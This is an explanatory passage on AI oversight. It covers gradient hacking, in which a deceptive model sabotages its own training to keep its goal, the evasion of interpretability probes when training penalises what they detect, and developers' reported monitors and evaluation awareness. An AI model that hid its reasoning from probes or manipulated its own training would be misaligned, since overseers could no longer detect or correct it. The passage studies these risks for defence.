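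The attacks on payments show that a test on honest data gives little assurance about data from someone who benefits from the score. Because these attacks inflate scores, they don't show how easy it would be to make a malicious input look ordinary, which is what an attacker facing a monitor would usually want.

### Models that shape their own gradients

In theory, the model itself could also interfere. *Gradient hacking*, an essay from 2019, considers a model that pursues its own goal and behaves well during training only to protect that goal. Such a model might act to influence how gradient descent changes it. For example, it could check whether its goal is intact and perform very badly if not. Any small change to the goal would then increase the loss, so training would not change the goal.

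A simplified example shows what this would mean for a would-be update. Let θ be the change in the model's goal, starting at zero, and let the loss be

−θ + Kθ²

In the loss −θ + Kθ², the first term is the data's pressure to change the goal, and the second is the penalty from the check. At θ = 0 the gradient is −1 for every K, so the would-be update looks the same with or without the check. But training keeps increasing θ if there is no check, and stops at θ = 0.005 if K = 100. Applying a real step longer than 0.01 would show the difference, because with K = 100 the loss would rise even though the gradient predicts a fall.

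The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Gradient descent can change the weights that implement the check, and lowering K reduces the loss whenever θ is not zero. The pressure to lower K is weak here because the gradient with respect to K is only 0.000025 at the stopping point. The essay accepts that training would probably remove a check that was making the model fail. Its argument depends on the model avoiding that failure, so that the penalty has almost no effect on the loss.

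In another of the essay's scenarios, developers have the resources to inspect the model only once, after training. A deceptive model might steer training towards a successor that does the same harmful things by habit, without any detectable reasoning about deception. The proposed remedy is to inspect the model throughout training, which requires tools efficient enough to run repeatedly.

None of this shows that a language model has shaped its gradients in this way. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, a speculative essay from February 2026, considers whether one Anthropic model did so with good results. The possibility of gradient hacking is a reason to compare forecasts with real updates at several points in training, though it is not yet known to have caused errors in existing monitors.

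### Does training on a signal ruin it?

People disagree about whether developers should use an interpretability signal to change training. Suppose a probe detects deception and training penalises whatever it detects. The model can reduce the penalty by becoming less deceptive or by representing deception in a way that the probe misses. Critics argue that continued training against the probe will eventually favour the second outcome and leave the developer with a reassuring but useless signal. They also object that developers who use interpretability in training lose an independent check on the result.

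Goodfire has drawn this criticism for its plan to select what a model learns from each example. It agrees that simple versions of training against a probe fail, but argues that the results depend on the details. In its work on hallucinations, the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model and supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. Training can change what the model writes, but not the activations that the frozen copy computes from a given text. Goodfire reports that this method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

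Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, to keep the test independent. Training needs fast tools, but a test before deployment can use slower, more thorough ones. Goodfire acknowledges that most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so a representation that defeats one tool may defeat the others. It also calls its possible solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use in frontier training.

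The hallucination result is good evidence that training on a signal doesn't always destroy it. Using a frozen copy prevents one way of evading the probe, but the model can still learn to write false statements that the copy represents as true. Choosing components of a gradient may also have different effects from applying a penalty based on a probe, though any repeated selection could favour lessons that the labels miss. The results of Jiang and colleagues' experiments with coding agents also depended on which detector supplied the penalty.

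A developer can test for this problem by having people check a sample of outputs throughout training. Suppose the probe's estimate of the hallucination rate falls from 20% to 2%, but the checkers find that the true rate has fallen only to 15%. The model has improved a little, but the probe has become much less accurate. A second detector can provide another comparison, as long as it plays no part in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep.

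### What developers report using

No developer's system card or safety report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a monitor based on the updates a model would make if trained on an input. Developers may use such monitors without disclosing it, but the interpretability methods they describe mostly read activations.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three methods that Anthropic tried as practical tools in its alignment assessment: sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which trace how internal features affect one another and the output; and activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

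The closest thing to a gradient signal appears in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attributions to find features that affected its behaviour. Anthropic used these gradients to rank internal features, not to measure how training on an input would update the model.

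Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring after the fact, classifiers that block actions, sandboxing and reviews of code changes. None of the monitoring layers named in its contents is based on gradients or updates.

Causal tests matter for activation signals too, as a more recent example shows. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored how strongly the internal readings connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The score reached the reporting threshold in 43% of transcripts. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.
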